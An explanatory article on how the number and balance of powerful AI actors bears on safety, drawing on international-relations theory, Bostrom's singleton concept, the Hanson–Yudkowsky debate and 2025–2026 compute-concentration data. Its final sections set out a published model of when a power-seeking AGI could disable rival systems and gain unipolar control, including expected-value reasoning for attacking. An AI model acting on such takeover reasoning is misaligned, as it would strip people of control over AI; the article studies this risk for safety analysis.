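# Unipolar and multipolar AI scenarios: how the number and balance of powerful AI actors bears on safety

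## Where the idea of polarity comes from

In discussions of AI, polarity means the number of powerful AI actors and the balance of power among them. A world is unipolar when one actor holds enough power that no other can check it, and multipolar when two or more actors are powerful and none can dominate the rest. A multipolar world with exactly two powerful actors is also called bipolar. The actor may be an AI system, the company that trained it or the government that gives it orders, and writers do not always say which they mean. The term comes from the study of international relations, where scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether a world with one, two or many great powers is the most peaceful. Writers on the risks of advanced AI similarly disagree about whether people would be safer with one very powerful AI actor or several.

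Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A superintelligence is one far more capable than people in nearly every field. An AI system is aligned if its goals are compatible with what people want, and misaligned if they are not. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and its length affects polarity. Suppose one company leads another by six months. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two companies go through nearly all of it at the same time. If it lasts three months, the first company has a superintelligence before the second begins takeoff.

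### One, two or many great powers

Scholars of international relations call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. Europe in 1914 was multipolar. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union was bipolar, and the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only great power, though scholars disagree about whether it still is.

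The best-known argument for two powers comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism. In his late Cold War essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz treats states much as economists treat firms in a market: he sets aside their differences of character and looks at how their situation constrains them. No authority stands above states, so each must provide for its own security. The weapons that make one state feel safer alarm its neighbours, so states become rivals even if none of them wants to. The number of great powers varies, and Waltz asks which number best keeps rivalry from turning into war.

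Waltz argues that two dominant powers keep the peace better than several because they depend less on their allies. In 1914 the partners on each side were about equally strong, so none could afford to lose another or was able to restrain one. When Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow or stand alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 Britain and France tried to present the United States with a fait accompli at Suez, and the United States opposed them because they needed it far more than it needed them. Two dominant powers also know whom to watch. Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia as a faraway country of which the British knew nothing, but President Truman could not say the same about Korea. Waltz concedes that two powers fixed on each other will tend to overreact. He thinks this is the smaller evil, since overreaction wastes money and perhaps leads to some limited wars,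 while miscalculation among many powers can start a general one. His evidence is weak because it comes largely from the Cold War, a single case in which both powers also had nuclear weapons, and it is hard to say how much of their caution came from there being only two of them and how much from the weapons.

Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued the reverse, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. Wayman gives their two reasons in *Bipolarity and War*. First, with only two sides, every quarrel is between the same opponents, who come to see each other as enemies. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on the next, so hostility has less chance to harden. Second, more powers divide each state's attention, which slows arms races. In the arms races that the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled, each side builds weapons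 in response to the other's, and this can escalate without limit. A state that has to watch five rivals responds less sharply to any one of them. Waltz agreed that attention would be divided but drew the opposite conclusion, that a government watching many rivals will misjudge one of them.

Wayman tested both positions against data on wars from 1816 to 1965 and concluded that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Power can be concentrated in two states, and, separately, alliances can harden into two camps. During the Second World War the alliances formed two tight blocs, yet power was spread among several states that depended on one another. When two states held most of the power, the wars that broke out were smaller, which favours Waltz. When alliances split into two camps, war was more likely, which favours Deutsch and Singer, but this held only in the twentieth-century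 data. These are correlations over a period with few great-power wars, and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued that the link between polarity of any kind and conflict is statistically weak. The distinction is still useful for AI, where the number of strong systems is a separate matter from how they line up with or against each other.

A third camp prefers a single power. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. No state would try to fight or rival the United States for long because none could hope to win, and the United States had the means and the motive to calm quarrels among other states. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, replied that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than a tenth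 of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war. He grants that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers, but that power can still fight weaker states, and weaker states can fight each other if it withdraws. He does not compare the total amount of war with what two or more great powers would produce, so his figures are evidence against the claim that unipolarity is peaceful, but they don't show that any other arrangement is more peaceful.

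Monteiro also refuses to use the word "stability", because scholars have changed its meaning several times. Waltz first used it to mean that an arrangement both lasts and adjusts peacefully, and later only that it lasts. An arrangement can last a long time without adjusting peacefully, as a tyranny that nobody can overthrow might.

### When the poles are AI actors

States suit this kind of theory because they are few, they hold territory, they want at least to survive, and the list of great powers changes slowly. In Waltz's account, it took the Second World War to turn a multipolar world into a bipolar one. AI actors are less fixed. A developer (an organisation that trains frontier AI models) can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers will hold, and a thousand copies could count as one actor or a thousand, depending on how one defines an actor. Companies can merge, and two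 AI systems could in principle agree to be replaced by a single successor that pursues the goals of both. A newcomer with enough money and chips can train a new system, or a thief can copy an existing one. Waltz assumes that states want to survive, but an AI system may not, because its goals depend on how its developer trained it.

Monteiro's definition of a unipolar world also leaves other states a good deal of freedom, and some of them can deter the strongest power from attacking. He lists eight such states besides the United States, from China to North Korea, all with nuclear weapons. If the strongest power could control how every other state behaved abroad, he would call it a hegemon and the world no longer unipolar. Writers on AI usually use "unipolar" to mean at least that degree of control. By their standard the 1990s were not unipolar, which is a reason to be careful about applying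 Wohlforth's or Monteiro's findings to AI.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary for polarity in AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

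The definition is broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom says even a self-enforcing moral code could qualify, if its followers give preferential treatment to each other. Once enough people follow the code, and if cheating is easy enough to detect, everyone else does better by joining too, and the code could become universal. If it were also detailed enough to steer the whole world's behaviour towards common goals, it would be a singleton with no ruler. A singleton could contain a vast variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every participant would rather not run.

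Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. He argues partly from history, extrapolating from the progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is loose evidence, because a trend towards larger units need not continue until there is only one. He also argues that technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, though cryptography might hinder it. One could form sooner if a breakthrough in AI gave one agency a decisive lead, which it could then use to stop others from catching up.

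*Superintelligence* (2014) calls that lead a decisive strategic advantage, defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, but might hold back out of scruple or fear that the attempt would fail. The book then divides possible futures after superintelligence into unipolar outcomes, in which a singleton forms, and multipolar outcomes, in which several powerful agencies remain and compete or bargain with each other.

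That division has changed how people in the field use the word "multipolar". Leo and Pablo (2021), in an encyclopedia entry on polarity for the Effective Altruism Forum, note that it sometimes covers any world with more than one centre of power. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, define a multipolar scenario as one where "no single AI or agent takes over the world". In this loose sense, a standoff between two superintelligences is multipolar, and so are a market with thousands of AI systems and the world as it has always been. This usage doesn't distinguish between two powers and many, a contrast that Waltz and his critics debated for decades.

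### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very fast, a burst they called "foom". The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected growth to be spread across an economy of many interdependent firms and tools.

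Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked whether a sensible investor would believe this plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart was as well placed as anyone to take a commanding lead in the world's technology, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

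Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field outperforms the next, and Yudkowsky agreed with every item. The gap widens when earlier wins make later wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when a valuable resource is easy to seize and hold. It narrows when information leaks, when rivals share standards, or when they need inputs from one another. With more competitors, the leader beats the runner-up by less but the average by more. Hanson thought leaks had been decisive in history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but the gains from farming and industry spread far more widely because knowledge leaked more easily by then.

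The disagreement was therefore about how much weight to give each factor. Yudkowsky gave most weight to differences in basic design and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought these explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that redesigns itself would be an extreme case. He also raised possibilities that fit software better than firms, not all of which favour a single winner. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the Internet could defend them against other AIs. But a successful AI might divide into descendants that diverge, and competitors able to make binding agreements to share their gains would end up less unequal.

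The two met again on stage in June 2011. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* quotes the motion, which was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one AI team could find a design change powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. No AI of the relevant kind existed to observe, so both men argued from analogy, Yudkowsky to evolution and Hanson to economic history. Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a slower takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* connects that dispute to polarity. In its account of a slow takeoff, ordinary political and business competition mostly decides the outcome,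 though the American and Chinese governments and the largest companies could perhaps steer it on their own.

The question of how many powerful AI actors to expect thus has a long history. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also touched on two questions that do not depend on its answer. The first is whether the number of actors affects safety at all, or only their goals do. It arises from Yudkowsky's objection to an earlier wording that treated dominance itself as unfriendly. He argued that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it had no wish to kill people or order them about. The second is whether anyone can influence the number. Hanson's advice assumes that someone can: he told anyone worried about a single dominant competitor to promote whatever narrows the gap, such as leaks and shared standards.

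## What is counted, and how evenly power is spread

The competitors in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate were sometimes firms, sometimes research projects and sometimes single AI systems. The unit matters because the same world can contain a few actors of one kind and very many of another. Most advanced AI in 2025 came from two countries, the United States and China, but each had several developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers five American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI), and several Chinese companies also train competitive models. The Next Web (2026) reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30.

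Nobody publishes the number of running copies of AI models, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing AI hardware. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went on running models for users. If one copy of a model occupied eight H100s, half of that computing power could run more than 100,000 copies at once. OpenAI also had around a billion users, each giving their own instructions. The count for 2025 therefore ranges from two to about a billion, depending on the unit.

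### Developers, models, copies, controllers and states

What to count depends on the risk being considered. For careless development, it makes sense to count developers, because they decide how carefully to test a system before releasing it. For the risk that every system will fail in the same way, it makes sense to count distinct models, because copies of one model share its hidden flaws, while models from separate training runs may have different ones. The number of copies determines how much work or damage a system can do at once. For the risk that a few people will gain power over everyone else, it makes sense to count controllers, meaning the people, companies or states whose instructions AI systems actually follow. States matter because they can pass and enforce laws that bind every developer on their territory.

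Controllers are the hardest to count, because several parties usually have some control over the same system. A customer sets the task, and the developer decides which tasks the system should refuse. The cloud company that owns the chips can switch them off, and a government may be able to order it to do so. Who is in charge makes little difference as long as they all want the same thing. When they disagree, the controller is whoever prevails, and nobody may know in advance who that will be.

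Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a small commercial version of this problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which they run on chips in their own data centres. The developer earns money from those chips but may not be able to switch them to its own research. Whether the chips count as the developer's computing power is debatable, and the choice may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

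The count also changes over a system's life. During training few actors matter, because few can afford the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a newcomer would have to match that. After training, the count depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that only sells access keeps the model on computers it rents or owns, and can withdraw it. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot take them back, and anyone with enough chips can run the model, alter it and give it orders. The number of controllers then jumps, even though there are no more developers or original models than before. In the long run the count could fall again, if systems merge or one defeats the rest, or it could rise, if copies that began identical drift apart. A forecast that AI "will be multipolar"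 is therefore too vague to be of much use unless it specifies what is being counted and when.

### Counting people and AI systems separately

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count humans and AI systems separately. They treat the relationship as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task to one or more systems. This gives four cases, each named with the humans first.

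| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a company gives its only system a task | Single/multi: a ministry directs a number of different systems |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: several states share one system | Multi/multi: many firms each use systems of their own |

The single human stakeholder can also be an institution, if it is united and well organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one human. Critch and Krueger call it an open research question when institutions meet this condition. A company whose board and chief executive give opposite orders does not meet it, at least for the time being. The number of AI systems is similarly uncertain. Programs that pass work to each other can be counted as several systems or as one composite system, and Critch and Krueger think both views may be useful.

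The grid helps because "unipolar" can refer to either axis. A dictator whom nobody can check could command a million different AI systems. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, a single superintelligence could carry out the laws, with billions of people deciding what it does. Someone who fears tyranny will prefer the republic, but someone who fears a flaw in the superintelligence may not, since no other system could stop it.

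Critch and Krueger doubt that the single/single case, with one stakeholder and one AI system, would last. They expect outsiders to want a share in any powerful system. Its creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what the system can do will try to reproduce it. Their multiplicity thesis is therefore that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful system, incentives to add more stakeholders, more systems or both will probably appear.

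These four routes differ in what they add. Selling copies adds controllers but no new model, whereas a rival's replication adds a model with its own goals and flaws. The multiplicity thesis also concerns only incentives. Outsiders may want a share and not get it if the first controller's system is strong enough to keep them out and stop them building their own. Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI could lead to a singleton in this way. The thesis is more convincing when the first system is valuable but not overwhelming, as the systems of 2026 are.

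Much technical safety research had concentrated on the single/single case, and Critch and Krueger ask whether people could manage the other cases without preparing for them. Their hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to end production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a warning, they cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came from the trading programs of competing owners. Such a crash can happen even if every program obeys its owner. They do not claim to know which example is the better guide, and they recommend preparing in either case.

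The grid covers only cases in which somebody is delegating, so it has no row for a system that follows nobody's instructions. It also counts actors without measuring how much power each one has, so two governments that share one system are a multi/single case even if one can overrule the other on everything.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies "polarity" to a risk instead of a world, which can cause confusion. A risk is single-agent if one AI tool or agent causes the harm, and multi-agent if the harm arises from interactions and nobody can trace it to one party. Chin classes the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as single-agent. That kind of catastrophe could still happen in a world with fifty developers, since one misused model would be enough.

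### Hard cases

Suppose a developer runs ten thousand copies of one AI system. Whether they count as one actor depends less on their shared training and developer than on whether they could come into serious conflict. If all the copies work on parts of one plan, none gains from another's failure. If the developer rents them to ten thousand customers, copies acting for a buyer and a seller will negotiate for different prices. Copies that keep learning from different experience might also end up with different goals. Scholars count countries in a similar way. They treat the United States as one power, even though its more than 300 million people disagree about a great deal, because its government can usually settle their disputes and act abroad on behalf of all of them.

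If a company sells the same model to two hostile states, the world is bipolar as long as the model does what it is told, and the two deployments will plan against each other. But if training left the model with a goal of its own, which it pursues whenever it can do so safely, both governments depend on the same unreliable model, and its copies may have more in common with each other than with either government. So the number of powers depends on whether training or instructions decide what the model does when the two conflict, and outside observers would find that hard to check. The company may also be a third power if it can send both customers an update.

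Writers who debate whether AI development should be centralised disagree about whether many companies under one regulator would count. Some call development centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. A regulator that sets safety standards or approves each new training run would not meet that definition. Their critics reply that if one body decides who may train which models and by what methods, development is centralised in every way that matters.

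The critics fear that each new powerful system is another chance of disaster, and a regulator who can refuse permission controls how often anyone takes that chance. The narrower definition suits people who instead fear that one group will have sole use of a very powerful technology, because a regulator can forbid a company to train a model without being able to use the company's models for its own ends. By the definition of polarity used here, ten companies under a strict regulator are still multipolar, provided that the regulator answers to courts or a legislature and does not command the systems. The world also has more than one gatekeeper unless the regulator is global, as it would if Washington and Beijing each had their own.

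**Many AI systems, one enforced agreement.** Bostrom would count even a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so a treaty among AI systems could be one too. That depends on whether a party can leave. If the others would have to fight a departing party and might lose, power is still divided among several parties, as it is under the treaties states sign today. If leaving is impossible, because the agreement has its own means of enforcement or every party has rebuilt itself to obey, the agreement is the highest authority and therefore a singleton, though the parties may still own and want different things. The agreement's scope also matters. A binding agreement about weapons alone would leave the systems free to compete over everything else, and that competition could still decide how much influence people keep.

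### Measuring the balance

A simple count treats a giant and a dwarf alike. Economists who study market concentration avoid this by squaring each firm's share of the market and adding up the squares. Political scientists use the inverse of the same sum to say how many parties a parliament effectively has. The formula works equally well for AI actors. If s₁, s₂ and so on are their shares of some resource, the effective number of actors is

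N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five developers with 20% each give an effective number of 1 / (5 × 0.04) = 5. If one developer has 60% and four others have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the effective number is 2.5. The sum of squares is the chance that two chips picked at random from the world's stock belong to the same owner. With N equal owners this chance is 1 in N, so dividing 1 by the chance gives the number of equal owners that would produce it.

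The effective number leaves out much about how power is distributed. Shares of 44, 44 and 12% also give 2.5, but here two developers are equal and the third is small, while in the earlier example one developer has a larger share than all its rivals combined. Reporting the largest share alongside the effective number helps distinguish such cases.

Alliances can also make the effective number misleading. If the four small developers join forces against the one with 60%, the shares become 60 and 40, and the effective number falls from 2.5 to 1.9. By this measure power has become more concentrated, yet the leader now faces a much stronger opponent. Wayman distinguishes between how concentrated power is and how the powers line up, and a single number can't measure both.

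The most serious omission is growth. Suppose the leader has 24% of some measure of capability and four rivals have 19% each. The effective number is just under 5, which is almost perfect equality. If everyone grows at the same rate, the number stays the same. If the leader's capability doubles every three months and its rivals' every six, the leader has 56% after one year and 83% after two, and the effective number drops to 2.8 and then to 1.4. Yudkowsky's recursivity is a reason to expect the leader to grow faster, and Hanson's leaks are a reason to expect rivals to keep up, but a snapshot of shares gives no evidence for either. The lag between first and second is more informative, which is why models of how one system might come to dominate the rest take it as an input.

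Finally, the formula has to be applied to a measurable resource, but the power that matters for polarity is the ability to check others, and no particular share of the world's chips confers that ability. Monteiro counts North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but a tiny economy, among the states that can deter the United States.

### How concentrated frontier AI is now

In 2026 the frontier looks multipolar if one counts models or developers, and concentrated if one counts countries, chip owners or chip makers.

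The top-ranked AI model changes often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a Decoder article based on Epoch's data, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 and that from then until the middle of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

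These changes are between models, however, and a new leading model can come from the developer that already led. In Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI had the top model from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 until June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Over those ten months, the leading model changed several times, but the leading developer changed only twice. Globaia, which also uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading developer since the release of GPT-4, so most of them must have happened outside those ten months.

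The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead from Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 by 154.7 to 153.4, but Epoch's interval around each score was more than nine points wide. It is safer to conclude that the top developers are close together than to say which led in a given month.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate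 the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also warns that some companies host open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. If four months is roughly right, anyone with enough chips can control a copy of a model nearly as good as the best from a few months earlier. The number of potential controllers is therefore very large, though how much they matter depends on how long takeoff lasts.

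Computing power is also spread fairly evenly among the largest American developers. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The largest share is 28%, and the effective number of developers is 4.5 out of a possible 5. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even if DeepMind is at the top of its interval and the others are at the bottom of theirs, the effective number is about 3.6. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the list covers only American developers so far, and including Chinese ones would raise the effective number somewhat.

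OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in computing power shrank in relative terms in 2025. Anthropic had 54% as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later. The absolute gap still tripled, from about 180,000 H100-equivalents to about 550,000. One year is too short to establish a trend.

Ownership of AI chips is distributed differently from their use. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for nearly half of the computing power the five developers use, but they rent almost all of it. Some of the companies they rent from are also competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it began renting from SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according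 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

That is about three times what Google DeepMind was using. The rest goes to cloud customers and Google's other products. If Google gave all of it to DeepMind, DeepMind would have more than half of the five developers' computing power, and the effective number would fall from 4.5 to about 3, even if Anthropic could replace the chips it rents from Google. Google is unlikely to do this, because it would have to break contracts and take needed computing power from its search and advertising businesses. Still, the present balance depends partly on what the owners of chips choose to do with them.

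There are even fewer actors further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60%, which means that the effective number of chip suppliers is below 2.8, no matter how the others split the rest. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC is not an AI actor in the usual sense, because it doesn't train or direct frontier models. But an invasion or blockade of Taiwan could change every developer's prospects at once, and so could a government with enough influence over the company.

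The United States leads other countries on every measure, but its margin varies greatly. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China 15%. The table gives effective numbers calculated from these shares and the national totals in The Next Web. The rows for investment and models include only the United States and China.

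| Measure | US share | Effective number of countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 96% | 1.1 | The Next Web |
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 63% | 1.9 | The Next Web |

An analyst could cite good figures to call the United States and China near equals or to call China negligible. Private investment figures leave out state funding, which makes China look weaker than it is. A count of notable models gives the year's best model the same weight as the thirtieth best. The Next Web reports that the performance gap between the two countries' models is under three percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with a 23-fold difference in private investment unless Chinese developers get more out of each dollar, learn from American work or draw on other funding.

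China's share of computing power also depends on the method. Epoch AI puts it at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, counting chips that Chinese companies own but not smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives about 11% from the same database by measuring electrical power instead of calculations per second. This figure is presumably higher because China's chips do fewer calculations per watt. Smuggling may be substantial, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

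All five developers on Epoch's list are subject to the American government, so how many actors they count as depends on what it does. While it lets them compete, they are several actors of similar size. If it took command of them in an emergency, as governments have done with other industries in wartime, they would become one actor. The main outside check on that actor would be a rival country about seven months behind in AI that has its own nuclear weapons.

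## Whether one AI system would come to dominate the others

AI developers are in a close race in 2026, but the arrival of AGI may end it, because a lead of a few weeks could be long enough for one system to disable the rest. In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one AGI plans strategically and seeks power. Their calculations do not apply if no system seeks power, or if people detect and disable the ones that do.

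### The lag-attack-defence model

A power-seeking AGI has a reason to disable any system that might later get in its way, and its best chance comes while it is ahead. Later systems have a reason to prepare a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this contest to four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
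- **Lag (LT)** is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an actor that has not completed a defence. Takeoff here refers to a shorter period than in most writing on AI, because it can end before the system is superintelligent.

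Suppose the first AGI appears on day 0. The earliest day on which it can attack is TT + AT. The second AGI appears on day LT, finishes its takeoff on day LT + TT, and has its defence ready on day LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds if it comes before the defence:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < DT + LT

The outcome is unipolar if the leading system can complete an attack before the second system completes a defence, and multipolar if it cannot. The lead therefore has to be longer than the extra time that an attack takes compared with a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the second system is 20 days behind, its defence would be ready 40 days after the leader's takeoff, but the attack comes after 30, so the leader wins. If the second system is 5 days behind, its defence is ready after 25 days and the attack fails. If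 attacking is quicker than defending, any lead is enough.

Takeoff time cancels out because both systems have takeoffs of the same length, so a longer takeoff delays them equally. This conflicts with the usual view that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which a project needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then becomes superintelligent three months before its nearest rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff changes none of the three times that matter. They concede that their reply holds only if the outcome depends on timing alone. If a much more capable attacker can break through a completed defence, Bostrom's argument applies again.

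### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses into a probability. The simpler one is to rank the lag, attack and defence times from longest to shortest. There are six possible orders, and the leader is certain to win in the four where attack time is not the longest. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might give those four orders a combined probability of 92%, which would make the chance of a unipolar outcome at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader also wins if the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence, but less than their sum.

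The other way is to give each time a probability distribution. Suppose that attack time (AT) averages 30 days, defence time (DT) 20 and lag time (LT) 20, and that each is normally distributed, independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 10 days. The leader wins if DT + LT − AT is above zero. This quantity has a mean of 20 + 20 − 30 = 10 days and a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 + 100), or about 17.3 days. Zero is 0.58 standard deviations below the mean, which gives the leader about a 72% chance of winning. If the average lag is only 5 days, the mean drops to −5 days and the leader's chance to 39%.

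A lag cannot be negative, but in the second case, with an average lag of 5 days and a standard deviation of 10, almost a third of the normal distribution is below zero. Cutting the lag's standard deviation to 2 days removes nearly all of this and gives 36%, so the error is small here.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own examples are more extreme. A unipolar outcome is nearly certain with averages of 60 days for lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, but has a probability of about 0.3% with averages of 15, 30 and 3. These examples use standard deviations of one to three days, whereas the time a superintelligence would need to disable a rival could be anything from minutes to years. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which changes matter than for predicting the outcome.

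### Whether an attack is worth the risk

So far the leader has attacked as soon as it could. A more careful system would weigh the chance of victory against the cost of failure. If p is its estimate of the chance that it will win, and u is how much it values each result, it attacks when

p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failed attack) > u(no attack)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of victory is above 50%, so the leader attacks at 72% but not at 39%.

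These values may be too favourable to peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that victory would be worth far more than either alternative, because a rival left alone may obstruct the leader's plans or overtake it and attack. If leaving the rival alone is worth 10 instead of 50, the leader attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 10%. The harm from a failed attack, such as retaliation or the loss of trade with the rival, deters the leader. If a failed attack is no worse than no attack, the leader should attack whenever it has any chance of winning.

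The second system's choice is easier. It should defend itself even if the defence will probably come too late, because a defence uses up some resources, while being caught without one means permanent defeat. It could also attack first, but this succeeds only if the leader has left itself open and the second system makes up its lag, that is, if LT + AT < DT. With averages of 30, 20 and 20 days, the chance of that is about 4%, even if the leader never attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect leaders to attack and followers to defend unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

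The years after the Second World War suggest that a leader may also hold back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) cites this as evidence that the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small to be decisive. Alternatively, the United States might have been able to win but held back because it expected to lose too much or did not want to rule the world. The first version of the model allows only Wu's explanation, while the version with costs and benefits allows both.

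### Several rivals, and doubt about who leads

To make the world unipolar, the leader has to defeat every rival. If it has a 72% chance against each of three rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all three is 0.72³, or about 37%. Given the values above, attacking is no longer worthwhile.

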